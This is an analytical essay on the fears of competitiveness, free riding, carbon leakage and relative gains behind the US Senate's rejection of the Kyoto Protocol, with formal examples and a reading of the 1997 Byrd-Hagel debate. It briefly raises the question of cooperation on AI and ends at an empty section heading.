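# Competitiveness fears and carbon leakage in climate negotiations, and what they suggest for cooperation on AI

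## What Kyoto asked of whom, and the fears this raised

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in December 1997, industrialised countries accepted numerical limits on their greenhouse gas emissions and developing countries did not. American diplomats helped write it, but the United States never joined. Five months before the final negotiation, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries while exempting developing ones such as China. Many people read that vote as rejecting a bargain because a rival would gain more from it. Whether they are right depends partly on which countries had targets, how the others came to have none, and what the senators feared.

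### The 1992 convention

Kyoto grew out of a looser treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments concluded in May 1992 and which entered into force in 1994. A conference in Toronto in 1988 had called for a worldwide cut in carbon dioxide of 20 per cent by 2005, but by 1989 only Sweden, the Netherlands and Norway had committed to stabilise or limit their emissions (Kuzemko 2026, *Phase I*). The convention's one numerical aim was that industrialised countries should bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. The European Community and Japan wanted a target and the United States opposed one. According to the United Nations University, the result was a voluntary goal.

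In Article 3 of UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, governments undertook to protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and this principle governed the division of labour. The responsibilities are common because every country has some, and differentiated because countries have contributed unequally to the problem and have unequal means of dealing with it. Under the same article, developed countries "should take the lead". The Convention does not specify how long they should lead or what the others should do afterwards, and much of the later quarrel stems from that omission.

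The convention applied the principle by sorting countries into lists. Annex I names the industrialised countries, which are the 1992 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, plus Russia and other formerly communist countries of Europe. Annex II names the same countries except the formerly communist ones. Morrissey (1996) explained to Congress in *Global Climate Change* that Annex II members must also help poorer countries with money and technology. All other countries counted as developing. The Senate counted 129 of them in 1997, including China, India and Brazil, as well as Mexico and South Korea, even though those two had joined the OECD by then.

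Like all parties, developing countries had to draw up inventories of their emissions and report on what they were doing about them, but they had no numerical emissions target to meet.

### From Berlin to Kyoto

At their first conference, in Berlin in the spring of 1995, the parties concluded that the voluntary aim was inadequate and agreed to negotiate something stronger by 1997. Under their decision, the Berlin Mandate (UNFCCC, *Report of the Conference of the Parties on Its First Session*, 1995), the new talks were to produce "quantified limitation and reduction objectives" for Annex I countries, for dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. For the other countries, the process would "not introduce any new commitments". This developing-country exemption was therefore one of the negotiation's starting terms, set more than two years before the parties agreed on a figure for any country.

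The cuts agreed at Kyoto were smaller than several governments had wanted. Small island states had proposed that Annex I countries cut their emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2005, and the European Union had proposed cuts of 10 per cent by 2005 and 15 to 20 per cent by 2010. The Annex I countries settled for an overall cut of at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. *International Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (Dessai, Lacasta and Vincent, 2003) lists the national targets: cuts of 8 per cent for the European Union, 7 per cent for the United States and 6 per cent for Japan, stabilisation for Russia and Ukraine, and permitted increases for Australia and Iceland.

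Article 3 of UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* turns each percentage into a budget:

allowed emissions, 2008–2012 = national percentage × emissions in 1990 × 5

The American percentage was 93, so the United States could have emitted 4.65 times its 1990 emissions over the five years. A country that expected to exceed its budget could buy unused allowances from another Annex I country, or pay for projects that cut emissions in a developing country and count the reductions as its own. Developing countries could therefore earn money from the treaty without having an emissions target.

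The protocol could also take effect without the United States. It needed ratification by 55 parties, including Annex I countries with at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. Russia's ratification met the emissions threshold, and the protocol entered into force in 2005.

### The argument over the exemption

The case for the exemption begins with past emissions. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, and a century and a half of burning coal and oil in Europe and America had contributed far more to the warming that worried governments in the 1990s than fuel burned in China or India had. Governments acknowledged this at the time. They noted in the preamble of the UNFCCC that "the largest share of historical and current global emissions" came from developed countries, and the US Senate had approved the convention with those words in it.

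A second and perhaps stronger argument is based on emissions per person. If every country had agreed at Kyoto to the American target of 7 per cent below 1990 levels, the average American could still have emitted about 19 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, and the average Chinese person about 2. Equal percentage cuts would have made this inequality permanent just as hundreds of millions of people were about to get electricity, steel-framed housing and motor transport.

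Income was also a factor. At Berlin, developing countries said they refused binding commitments because their priority was development and eradicating poverty, and because they were less able to pay for reductions, according to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*. The parties had already acknowledged in the convention's preamble that these countries' energy use would need to grow.

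Opponents' first objection was environmental, since a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) called exempting developing countries "environmentally flawed" and said their emissions were expected to overtake those of the OECD as early as 2015. If so, total emissions would rise even if Annex I countries met all their targets. Morrissey had reported a year before the vote that some members of Congress also worried that different obligations might put the United States at a disadvantage in world markets.

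They also objected to where the line was drawn and to the fact that it was fixed. South Korea and Bangladesh both counted as developing countries. A country could volunteer for Annex I, but no level of income or emissions would move it there automatically, and Morrissey noted the complaint that the 1996 round of talks had again made no provision for such a transition. Even Timothy Wirth, the American under-secretary of state who led the administration's work on climate, wanted what he called a "graduation to compliance" for developing countries.

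Both sides assumed that emissions in developing countries would rise. The convention's preamble presents the rise as something poor countries need, while the Senate's resolution gives it as the reason for not signing. The argument from emissions per person seems hard to answer as a defence of Kyoto's starting point, because a treaty that held China to its 1990 level would have been indefensible, and China would not have signed it. The argument is a much weaker justification for an exemption with no threshold at which it would end, and on that point the critics had the stronger case.

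### American and Chinese emissions

The table gives carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry. China's totals for the 1990s come from chinadata.live's *CO2 Emissions*, which compiles data from the Global Carbon Project and the International Energy Agency. The American totals for those years are round figures. For 2026, Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a world total of 38.2 billion tonnes, 32 per cent of it from China, and CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) puts the American share at 13 per cent. The two countries' 2026 totals are calculated from those shares, and the figures per person are totals divided by population.

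| | 1990 | 1997 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, billion tonnes | 2.5 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| United States, billion tonnes | about 5.1 | about 5.6 | 5.0 |
| China, tonnes per person | 2.2 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| United States, tonnes per person | about 20 | about 21 | 14.5 |

In 1990 the United States emitted twice as much carbon dioxide as China in total and about nine times as much per person. It now emits well under half as much in total, but still about two thirds more per person. The pattern is the same when methane and the other greenhouse gases are included. China produced 29.5 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2025 and the United States 11.1 per cent, according to European Union data reported by Gratton (2026) in *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025*. That is roughly 11 tonnes per person in China. Aqal Group's *Annual Emissions Report* puts the American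 figure at 17.5 tonnes.

The senators' forecast was therefore sound, at least about China. The argument from past emissions has also weakened, though it still has some force. Carbon Brief's *China's emissions have now caused more global warming than EU* calculated that by the end of 2023, China's cumulative carbon dioxide emissions since 1850 had passed those of the 27 EU countries. Per person alive today, however, China's total is 227 tonnes and the EU's is 682.

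None of this was visible in the statistics negotiators had in 1997, when China produced about 15 per cent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide. They could see that the American target was demanding. American emissions had risen by about a tenth since 1990, so a target of 7 per cent below the 1990 level meant about 15 per cent below the 1997 level, before any use of purchased allowances. China, whose emissions had grown by 40 per cent in the same seven years, had no limit. This contrast raised several different fears.

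### Five terms, with examples from steel and cement

A state's *absolute gain* from an agreement is how much better off it is than it would be without one. If a climate treaty costs a country $1 billion in lost steel output and spares it $3 billion in storm damage, its absolute gain is $2 billion.

*Relative gains* are what a state gets from an agreement compared with what a rival gets. If a treaty exempts the rival's steelworks, one country might gain $2 billion while its rival gains $5 billion. Both are better off, but the first country has fallen $3 billion behind. A government that looks only at its absolute gains will sign, but one that cares enough about its standing against the rival may refuse, giving up $2 billion to deny the rival $5 billion.

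*Free riding* means benefiting from others' restraint without bearing a share of the cost. A country free rides if it runs its cement kilns as before and enjoys the milder climate that results from other countries cleaning up theirs. The term is usually a criticism, and whether China deserved it in 1997 depends on how much of the cost one thinks it owed then. Defenders of the exemption would say it owed little or none.

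*Competitiveness fear* is the worry that firms under a rule will lose sales, investment or jobs to firms outside it. For example, a steelmaker in Ohio who has to pay for his carbon emissions might worry about losing sales to a mill in Hebei that does not.

*Carbon leakage* is a rise in emissions in unregulated countries caused by regulation elsewhere. If cement plants in Spain cut their emissions by 100 tonnes under a carbon price, and plants in Morocco emit 30 tonnes more because they now supply some of the Spanish plants' customers, 30 tonnes have leaked. The *leakage rate* is the rise in unregulated countries divided by the cut in regulated ones, which here is 30 per cent.

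These worries are distinct, though easily confused, because a small change in the facts can remove one and leave another. If the Ohio steelmaker loses his orders to a foreign mill that runs on hydroelectric power, he loses just as much business, but there may be no leakage. If the orders go to Canada instead of China, the loss to Ohio is the same, but a senator concerned about relative gains against China will mind much less. And if nobody traded steel or cement across borders, no mill would have a foreign competitor to fear, yet a country that did nothing would still benefit from everyone else's cuts.

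A single speech can combine all four complaints. Imagine a senator who asks why America should close its mills so that China can take the orders, burn dirtier coal to fill them, grow powerful on the proceeds and enjoy a climate that Americans have paid for. He has voiced, in order, fears about competitiveness, leakage, relative gains and free riding. A charge on the carbon in imported steel would partly address the first two, and the last would no longer apply if China accepted a share of the cost. The complaint about power might remain even then, because China could still gain more than the United States. The Senate's resolution also mixed complaints, listing job losses and trade disadvantages alongside the charge that the exemption was environmentally flawed. Hostility to the exemption, or even the mention of China, is therefore poor evidence of relative-gains worries in particular.

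Kyoto is usually contrasted with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. That treaty also concerned a global atmosphere, traded goods and developing countries that wanted room to grow, but the United States was among the first to ratify it and every country has since joined. Did worries about relative gains undermine the climate regime, or did one of the other fears? And is climate or ozone the better guide to what governments will face if they try to agree on limits to artificial intelligence, where a country that restrains its own developers may also worry about a rival that does not?

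## What theory predicts about relative gains, free riding and leakage

Political scientists were arguing about relative gains well before the Senate voted on Kyoto. Realists started from the fact that no world government protects states from one another. According to Long's *Cooperation and Conflict in International Relations*, they concluded that cooperation is rare and tenuous because agreements are hard to enforce and each state would rather gain more than its partner. Neoliberal institutionalists thought that states care mainly about absolute gains and that the main obstacle to cooperation is cheating, which a treaty with good monitoring can reduce.

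Joseph Grieco gave the realist answer in a 1988 article, *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*. He argued that even if monitoring is perfect and nobody cheats, a government may refuse a bargain that would strengthen its partner more than itself, because the partner may one day be an enemy. This fits the complaint about Kyoto better than the institutionalists' diagnosis does, since China could have pulled ahead under the treaty while keeping all its promises. But Grieco's main evidence came from trade talks between the United States and Western Europe. If relative gains could block agreement between military allies, they should block it nearly everywhere, yet governments signed many trade agreements in those decades.

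### A worked example

How strong the worry has to be depends on the numbers. Let a state give weight r to its lead over its rival and the remaining weight, 1 − r, to its own gain. The value it places on an agreement is then

U = (1 − r) × own gain + r × (own gain − rival's gain)

which simplifies to

U = own gain − r × rival's gain

When r is 0, the state ignores its rival's gains, and when r is 1, it cares only about the difference between its own gains and its rival's. U is zero without an agreement, so the state accepts an agreement if U is above zero.

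Suppose a treaty gives a bound state a gain of 2 and its exempt rival a gain of 6, and let r be the weight each state puts on the other's gain. The bound state values the treaty at 2 − 6r, so it accepts only if r is below 1/3. A government that cares twice as much about its own gain as about its lead has an r of exactly 1/3 and is indifferent. The rival values the treaty at 6 − 2r and accepts at any value of r.

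When both sides gain equally from an agreement, neither has a reason to refuse it, but each is still tempted to cheat, and rivalry strengthens that temptation. Suppose each side gains 4 if both comply, while a side that cheats alone gains 6 and the other loses 1. If neither side cares about relative gains (r = 0), cheating is worth 2 more than complying. At r = 0.4, it is worth 4 more, because the cheat also values the other side's loss.

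Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states. He thought they even gave a reason to treat world politics as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither cheated. But he found that relative gains matter much less if the states did not already face such a dilemma, and less still when there are more than two states.

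In the example, concern for relative gains is less of an obstacle when more states take part. If a third state gains 2 and the bound state compares itself with the average of the other two, that average is 4, so U is 2 − 4r and the limit on r rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With nine states that each gain 2 alongside the rival, the average falls to 2.4 and the limit rises to 5/6, so only a government that cared very strongly about its relative standing would refuse.

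It is less clear that this would have helped Kyoto. The limit rises only because the third state gains less than the rival. If the third state were also exempt and gained 6, the average would stay at 6 and the limit at 1/3. Kyoto exempted well over a hundred countries. The calculation also assumes that the bound state cares equally about every other country's gain. If it puts four fifths of the weight on its chief rival and one fifth on the third state, the limit is about 0.38, hardly better than with two states. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a small number of states are central, and the United States and China are central to any climate treaty. But the Senate's complaint in 1997 covered Mexico and South Korea as well as China, which suggests that its worries were not confined to one rival.

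If the bound state's own gain falls from 2 to −1 and the rival's stays at 6, the state values the treaty at −1 − 6r. This is below zero at every r, including 0, so the state refuses even if it doesn't care what the rival gains. Someone who sees only the refusal, and perhaps hears an angry speech about the rival's gain, cannot tell whether r was large or zero. To establish a relative-gains motive, one has to show that the state would have accepted the same gain for itself if the rival had gained less.

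These calculations all compare the treaty with no treaty. But Kyoto could take effect without the United States, so the American choice was between joining and staying out while others went ahead. Suppose the state would gain 3 by free riding on the others' cuts, and the rival would still gain 4. The state then stays out even at r = 0, because 3 is more than the 2 it would gain by joining, so rivalry isn't needed to explain this refusal either. Refusing would also do little for a state worried about its rival, because it would lower the rival's gain only from 6 to 4.

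### When a rival's gain is dangerous

The formula does not specify what determines r. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced it to the constraints states face, whereas much of the debate had traced it to what states want, with realists assuming that they want to be ahead and institutionalists that they want to be rich. The states in Powell's model want only their own prosperity, but they can fight, and the side that gained more from earlier cooperation has an advantage if they do. If war would be too destructive to be worth starting, both sides can accept unequal gains. If war could be worth starting, a state may have to turn down a gain of 2 that brings its rival 6, because the rival could later use the difference to take more than 2 from it.

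On this account, r measures how much a state stands to lose from a rival's gains. If every extra billion dollars a rival gains would eventually cost the state $200 million in extra defence spending or lost disputes, a government that cares only about its own citizens will act as though r were 0.2. Such a government should worry more about a rival's gains in missiles than in rice, and more about China's gains than Canada's.

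*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post that recommends Powell's articles, goes further and argues that the distinction obscures more than it reveals, since the division of a good is always relative. In its example, India and China are in a dispute, and accepting the status quo means that China keeps what it has and India gets less than it wants. A treaty that divided a fixed world total of emissions would work the same way, because every tonne allotted to one country would be a tonne less for the others. Kyoto set no such total, and the United States could have cut its emissions without transferring anything to China, so it is still worth separating absolute from relative gains here.

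*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attack and can take territory, but they also help a state get its way in disputes that never lead to war. Both states would be better off if they armed less and settled their disputes by agreement, but if they cut arms too far, attack becomes worthwhile. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint. It is tighter than one might expect because the more a state spends on arms, the less it gains from peace. Attack then looks better by comparison, so its neighbour has to arm more to deter it. Older theories of the security dilemma blamed wasteful arming on peaceful states' uncertainty about whether others were peaceful too. In Fearon's model, the waste comes from the cost of deterrence itself.

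Powell's and Fearon's work raises the question of whether China could have used its gain from the Kyoto exemption against the United States. It could have done so only slowly. Extra steel orders add to national income, which eventually pays for armies, but the emission limits applied for only five years and did not cover weapons. The theory suggests a small r for Kyoto and a larger one for an agreement on something with direct military uses.

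Rivalry can also help climate policy. If a measure costs a state 1 and its rival 6, the formula gives −1 + 6r, so any state with an r above 1/6 will want it. Noah Gordon, IP Quarterly's climate columnist, reports that a Democratic senator said a proposed US carbon border tax had some bipartisan support because China would be a "big loser". The Inflation Reduction Act was the largest climate investment in American history, and Joe Manchin, the senator whose vote decided its fate, defended it partly as a way to avoid relying on China for critical minerals.

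### Free riding and its critics

Economists have more often blamed free riding than rivalry for the weakness of climate policy. In the textbook account, a country gains, say, $10 from each tonne of carbon dioxide that anyone keeps out of the atmosphere, and the world gains $100. Acting alone, the country makes every cut that costs less than $10 a tonne and none that costs more. The world would benefit from cuts costing between $10 and $100, but each government would like the others to make them. A treaty is supposed to get countries to make these more expensive cuts.

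In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (working paper 2018, revised version published 2020), Aklin and Mildenberger doubted that governments think this way. They took the theory to imply that governments would match one another's policies and do little until a formal agreement limited free riding. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, and found weak evidence for both patterns. In their view, domestic conflict between those who gain from climate policy and those who lose by it drives governments, which adopt policies "regardless of what other countries do" and with or without a treaty to restrain free riders.

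Gordon cites similar work by Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale, who describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause warming, such as oil rigs, and owners of assets that warming harms, such as coastal property. Texas generates more renewable electricity than California, which Gordon attributes to executives who saw that they could get rich from wind turbines. When Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, China did not scale back its clean energy plans, and in 2020 Xi Jinping promised net zero emissions by 2060. *Global Climate Policy beyond the Paris Agreement* argues that treaty designers treated climate change as a collective-action problem for decades and so paid too little attention to the interests that obstruct policy at home.

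Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in *Comment* that the tests were uninformative, because standard models of collective action imply neither of the patterns that Aklin and Mildenberger looked for. The textbook country makes its $10 cuts without any treaty, so action without an agreement is not evidence against free riding. It also keeps making them if a neighbour doubles or abandons its own, because avoiding a tonne is still worth $10 to it, so the lack of matching is not evidence either. If damage grows faster as the atmosphere warms, the country will even cut a little less when others cut more. China's steadiness after 2017 is therefore about what both theories predict.

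Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) held to their position in a reply in the same issue of the journal, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Kennard and Schnakenberg seem to be right about the logic. But if free riding is compatible with a government acting alone, then a government's inaction is not by itself proof of free riding, though people had treated it as proof for years. A fairer test would be whether governments make expensive cuts only when a treaty gets others to do the same.

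The two accounts are compatible. Domestic conflict may determine how much of the $10 a government counts, so one beholden to coal owners might count only $2. A government run by environmentalists would count all of it and would still have some reason to leave the $60 cuts to other countries. Foreign agreements can also change domestic politics. Gordon, who thinks domestic interests matter more than US-China relations, grants that the two countries' 2014 agreement prepared the way for the Paris Agreement, and that carmakers can ask for help with electric vehicles only if foreigners want to buy them.

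### Why leakage weakens a treaty without any rivalry

Leakage lowers the return on a country's own cuts. Go back to the country that gains $10 from each tonne kept out of the atmosphere. At a leakage rate of 30 per cent, each tonne cut at home removes only 0.7 tonnes from the world total, which is worth $7. The country therefore drops the cuts that cost between $7 and $10. In general,

highest cost worth paying per tonne = benefit per tonne × (1 − leakage rate)

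The same holds for a group of countries under a treaty. Suppose the members have agreed on cuts that cost $40 a tonne and bring them a combined benefit of $50 a tonne. Without leakage, they gain $10 a tonne. Leakage of 30 per cent reduces the benefit to $35, so they lose $5 a tonne. They would then be right to give up those cuts, even if none of them cared how well outsiders were doing.

Leakage also makes it more attractive to stay outside a treaty. If factories or orders move to a free rider, it gets the jobs as well as the milder climate. Each country that leaves gives production another place to go, which tends to raise the leakage rate for the remaining members and gives the next one a stronger reason to leave. Governments that foresee this may agree only to small cuts. Some leakage occurs even if no factory loses an order, because when members burn less coal and oil, the world price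 falls and outsiders buy more. How much all this threatens a treaty depends on the leakage rate, on which economists have disagreed.

If the state does care about its rival's gain, leakage makes the treaty less attractive in two ways. Suppose leakage cuts the bound state's gain from 2 to 1 and raises the rival's from 6 to 7. The treaty is then worth 1 − 7r, and the value of r below which the state will sign falls from 1/3 to 1/7. A government with an r of 0.2 would have signed without leakage but now refuses. Its ministers could truthfully give leakage, lost industry or the rival's advantage as the reason.

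### Four explanations of a refusal

A government may reject a treaty because joining would leave it worse off, regardless of what others gain. This is the −1 case in the example, and the loss may include sales lost to foreign competitors. The government may also want to free ride, or refuse to contribute while others free ride. It may object to a rival gaining more than it does. Or the treaty may benefit the country as a whole but hurt people with the power to block it.

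A free-riding government should care whether joining a treaty changes what other countries do. If China will accept limits only when the United States does, joining secures Chinese cuts that the United States would not otherwise get, but if China will accept limits anyway, the United States can benefit without joining. Voters who reason this way should be more willing to make a sacrifice under a treaty that binds many countries than to make the same sacrifice alone, but foreign cuts that have already happened should not make them more willing to support new ones at home.

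The relative-gains explanation makes a narrower prediction because it concerns a particular rival. A government worried about China's relative gains should object far more to an exemption for China than to one for an ally, and Chinese limits will satisfy it only if they reduce China's advantage enough. In the example, limits that cut the rival's gain from 6 to 3 would raise the bound state's threshold from 1/3 to 2/3, which may or may not be enough.

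If the conflict over climate policy is domestic, foreign concessions should change few minds. The owners of a coal mine that sells to nearby power stations lose just as much from a carbon limit when Chinese mines have one too. Steelmakers compete with Chinese mills, so they might drop their opposition if those mills also faced a limit.

| Explanation of refusal | What speeches should stress | What should happen once the rival accepts limits | What public opinion should look like |
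|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cost | Energy prices, growth, jobs and doubts about the benefit; foreigners appear mainly as competitors for sales | Refusal continues unless the rival's limits lift the country's own gain above zero; a cheaper target could win acceptance even with the rival exempt | Support falls as the cost to households rises; other countries matter through cost and effectiveness |
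| Free riding | Demands that others do their share, and claims that cuts made alone achieve little | The country joins if the rival's limits depend on its joining, and stays out if they do not | A joint treaty is more popular than the same cuts made alone; cuts that others make anyway add no support |
| Relative gains | A named rival's growth and power, with little complaint about exempt allies | The country joins only if the rival's advantage shrinks enough, and bargains hard over the rival's terms | Support falls as the named rival gains more, even with costs at home and world emissions unchanged |
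| Domestic conflict | Divisions by industry, region and party; the rival's exemption is one objection among several | The same opponents raise other objections; policy changes when a different coalition takes power | Opinion divides by party and livelihood, and other countries' conduct changes it little |

Speeches are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence because speakers can have reasons to hide their motives. A senator from a coal state will win more support by talking about China than about a mine owner's profits, and no government announces that it intends to free ride. Senators can vote for the same resolution for different reasons, so a unanimous vote does not rule out the domestic explanation, though it seems to count against it.

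A government's behaviour after its rival accepts limits is harder to fake, but signing at that point would not show why it had refused before. Chinese limits would slow the growth of world emissions and reduce the number of steel orders Ohio loses to foreign producers, so they could raise the American gain from −1 to 1 while reducing China's. An American government that then signed might have been worried about its own costs, about China free riding or about China gaining more. Continued refusal would be more informative, since it would suggest domestic opposition or costs that Chinese limits do not affect. Relative gains would be the most likely motive only if the treaty now clearly benefited the United States and its government still refused because China was gaining more.

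## The documents and interviews on the US rejection of Kyoto, 1995 to 2001

Members of Congress objected to exempting developing countries even before governments agreed to do it. In March 1995, shortly before the Berlin conference, a House committee asked for assurances that the United States would not sign a treaty that left out major emitters. American diplomats still accepted the exemption in the Berlin Mandate. According to *Why the United States did not become a party* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010), many senators were angry that the administration had ignored them, and their anger led to the idea of a formal resolution. In July 1996 the administration went further and called for legally binding targets for Annex I countries.

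On 12 June 1997 Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced Senate Resolution 98. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997) lists 46 sponsors that day. Byrd told the Senate that factories would move to countries without emissions limits because operating there would be cheaper, and that West Virginia had already seen too much of this. By the vote six weeks later, the resolution had 65 sponsors.

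### The two conditions and what senators took them to mean

The resolution set two conditions for any climate agreement the United States might sign, at Kyoto or later. If the agreement put new limits on Annex I countries, it also had to contain "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". The agreement also must not "result in serious harm to the economy of the United States". The Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) contains the final text and the debate.

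On 25 July 1997, after a debate limited to two hours, the Senate passed the resolution by 95 votes to none, with five senators absent. Clinton was legally free to ignore both conditions, because a sense-of-the-Senate resolution states an opinion and has no legal force. But a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. The Senate never voted on the Kyoto Protocol itself.

Byrd, its main author, read the condition on developing countries less strictly than it sounds. He said that the resolution did not call for identical commitments and that each country's should be "of a pace and kind consistent with their industrialization". On his reading, a developing country could start with a modest commitment and tighten it later, as long as it was bound from the start. John Kerry of Massachusetts, who had not sponsored the resolution, said that a country short of money or technology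 might need five years or longer to reach a goal and still comply. Joseph Lieberman thought that rich countries could make numerical cuts first if the others followed before the period ended. Jeff Bingaman had feared that the text required the world's poorest countries to match the United States at once, and agreed to vote for it after Byrd told him it did not.

Other supporters understood the resolution differently. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, said that developing nations would have to comply with "the same regulations at the same time". Mitch McConnell of Kentucky also wanted equal emission levels and timetables. Jon Kyl of Arizona voted for the resolution but complained that its wording was ambiguous and that a developing country could accept the timetable with a target so lax that it changed nothing.

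Byrd and Kerry disagreed about whether the resolution contradicted the Berlin Mandate. Kerry said that it did not, Byrd replied that it did and that he had meant it to, and Kerry then amended his remark. Kerry favoured emissions trading, Byrd thought it worth exploring, and Hagel opposed it in any form.

According to Senator Max Baucus, Timothy Wirth, the under-secretary of state, had called the resolution "largely on the button". The resolution was easy to vote for, since Wirth could praise it and opponents of any treaty could sponsor it. The 95–0 result is therefore poor evidence of why senators disliked the exemption.

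### The debate of 25 July 1997

Twenty-four senators spoke or submitted written statements, and most of them used several arguments. The most common argument was cost. Hagel cited an estimate by Charles River Associates, an economic consultancy, that holding emissions at 1990 levels would reduce growth by 1 per cent a year at first and by 3 per cent later. He added an estimate from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, that the treaty would destroy between 1.25 and 1.5 million jobs. The Congressional Record also contains very different figures for job losses: 250,000 in a newspaper article that Hagel submitted, just under 2 million from Lott, and 600,000 a year from Wendell Ford of Kentucky. The administration, which might have narrowed the range, had just abandoned its own economic model.

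Hagel also doubted that there was a problem to solve. He called the science "inconclusive and contradictory" and said that nobody should devise a solution before being certain of the problem. James Inhofe of Oklahoma said he would vote for the resolution and then oppose the treaty whatever happened, partly because he did not believe the science. Kyl favored waiting. A Chinese promise to limit emissions would have done little to answer these objections. Kerry remarked that some of the resolution's sponsors did not want any treaty.

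Byrd disagreed with them about the science. At 79, he said that droughts, floods and storms seemed more severe than in his youth, and he thought the evidence of human influence on the climate was strong enough to justify acting at once. But he objected that a treaty binding half the world would leave developing countries free to pollute and to "siphon off American industries".

#### Factories and emissions moving abroad

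Eleven senators warned that American jobs or factories would move abroad. Barbara Mikulski, a Maryland Democrat, said that jobs were her one simple reason for supporting the resolution. Several of the eleven relied on a draft study by the Argonne National Laboratory for the Department of Energy. The study looked at what would happen if the government constrained six energy-intensive American industries: oil refining, chemicals, paper, iron and steel, aluminium, and cement. Hagel read out its conclusion that emissions "would not be reduced significantly" and that the main effect would be to shift output, employment and emissions to countries outside the treaty.

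Frank Murkowski of Alaska said that, according to the study, 20 to 30 per cent of the basic chemical industry could move to developing countries over 15 to 30 years, with the loss of 200,000 jobs. He added that steel production could fall by 30 per cent, with the loss of 100,000 jobs, and that every primary aluminium plant in the country could close by 2010. Byrd was more careful with the study than most of his colleagues. He called it preliminary and said its worst case worried him.

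Ford made the boldest claim, that every ton the rich countries cut would be "made up and then some in the developing world". If he meant carbon leakage, he was claiming a leakage rate above 100 per cent. But he may have been adding leakage to the growth in emissions that developing countries would have had anyway. Suppose China will emit 5 billion tonnes more whatever the United States does. An American cut of 1 billion tonnes still leaves the world total 1 billion tonnes lower than it would have been. China's growth makes the American cut look small and is a good reason to want China in the treaty, but only leakage can cancel the cut. Hagel also confused the two when he said that the treaty would bring no net reduction because emissions elsewhere would rise.

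#### Fair shares

Complaints about free riding were nearly as common as complaints about jobs. Byrd compared the world to a boat, where one half cannot sink while the other stays afloat. Mike Enzi of Wyoming said of the American negotiators, "I see a lot of give, but I am still looking for the take." Wirth had told the Senate that the United States should pull a heavier oar at the beginning, and McConnell answered that a boat with one heavier oar goes round in circles.

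Larry Craig of Idaho argued that American cuts would achieve very little without cuts by other countries. He showed a chart in which, even if the United States became a forest with no emissions, the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere in 2100 would hardly change. This is the ordinary free-riding problem, and it doesn't depend on leakage or rivalry.

A few senators acknowledged the case for the exemption. Patty Murray of Washington cited past emissions per person and ability to pay, and said rich countries should help the others with money and technology. Bingaman said the world should expect much more of South Korea than of Gambia. Both wanted developing countries to accept some commitment, and they voted yes.

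#### Coal states, farm states and coasts

Senators spoke largely for the industries of their own states. McConnell mentioned 25,000 Kentuckians whose jobs depended on coal, Enzi said he came from the largest coal-producing state, and Spencer Abraham said Michigan would suffer more than its share. Pat Roberts of Kansas warned farmers about limits on diesel and on methane from cattle, and submitted a letter of protest that 18 agricultural organisations had sent to Clinton the previous November. By contrast, Ron Wyden pointed out that Oregon already had mandatory limits on carbon dioxide and a prosperous economy. John Chafee was worried about rising seas in Rhode Island, and Kerry said environmental technology was one of the fastest-growing industries in Massachusetts.

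The domestic explanation predicts this pattern, though the vote does not show it. Party mattered less than one might expect, since Byrd and Ford were Democrats from coal states. Organised labour, manufacturers and farmers also opposed the treaty together, an unusual alliance that Hagel emphasised. By voting for the resolution, a senator avoided having to explain himself to all three groups, and he could still tell environmentalists that he wanted a better treaty.

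#### China, and Europe

Relative gains were a minor theme, and McConnell came closest to raising them. He said the treaty would give "a significant advantage to our competitors" and that the United States should not bargain away economic advantages it had worked hard to achieve. But the losses he listed were in Kentucky's mines and in the local factories of General Electric, Ford and the Japanese company Toyota. Abraham likewise objected to developing countries gaining "competitive advantages" while developed countries suffered.

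Nobody argued that China would turn its extra income into military power. The national security worries were that the treaty would restrict fuel for American forces or that the United Nations would police American companies. Fourteen senators mentioned China, and eight of them also named Mexico, a neighbour, or South Korea, a military ally. Byrd said the purpose was not to choke off Mexico's or China's development. Baucus thought China could be persuaded to join because it had more people at risk from rising seas and violent weather than any other nation.

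The senators' remarks about Europe are even harder to explain as fear of China. The European Union planned to meet its target jointly, with Belgium cutting its emissions by 10 per cent while Portugal increased its own by 40 per cent. Kerry called this arrangement anti-competitive. Chafee feared that it would let Europe "steal a competitive march on the United States", and noted that American exports to the EU, at $128 billion, were more than ten times those to China. These senators worried about losing sales to any competitor, including European allies that were proposing a deeper overall cut than the United States was.

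### What became of the forecasts

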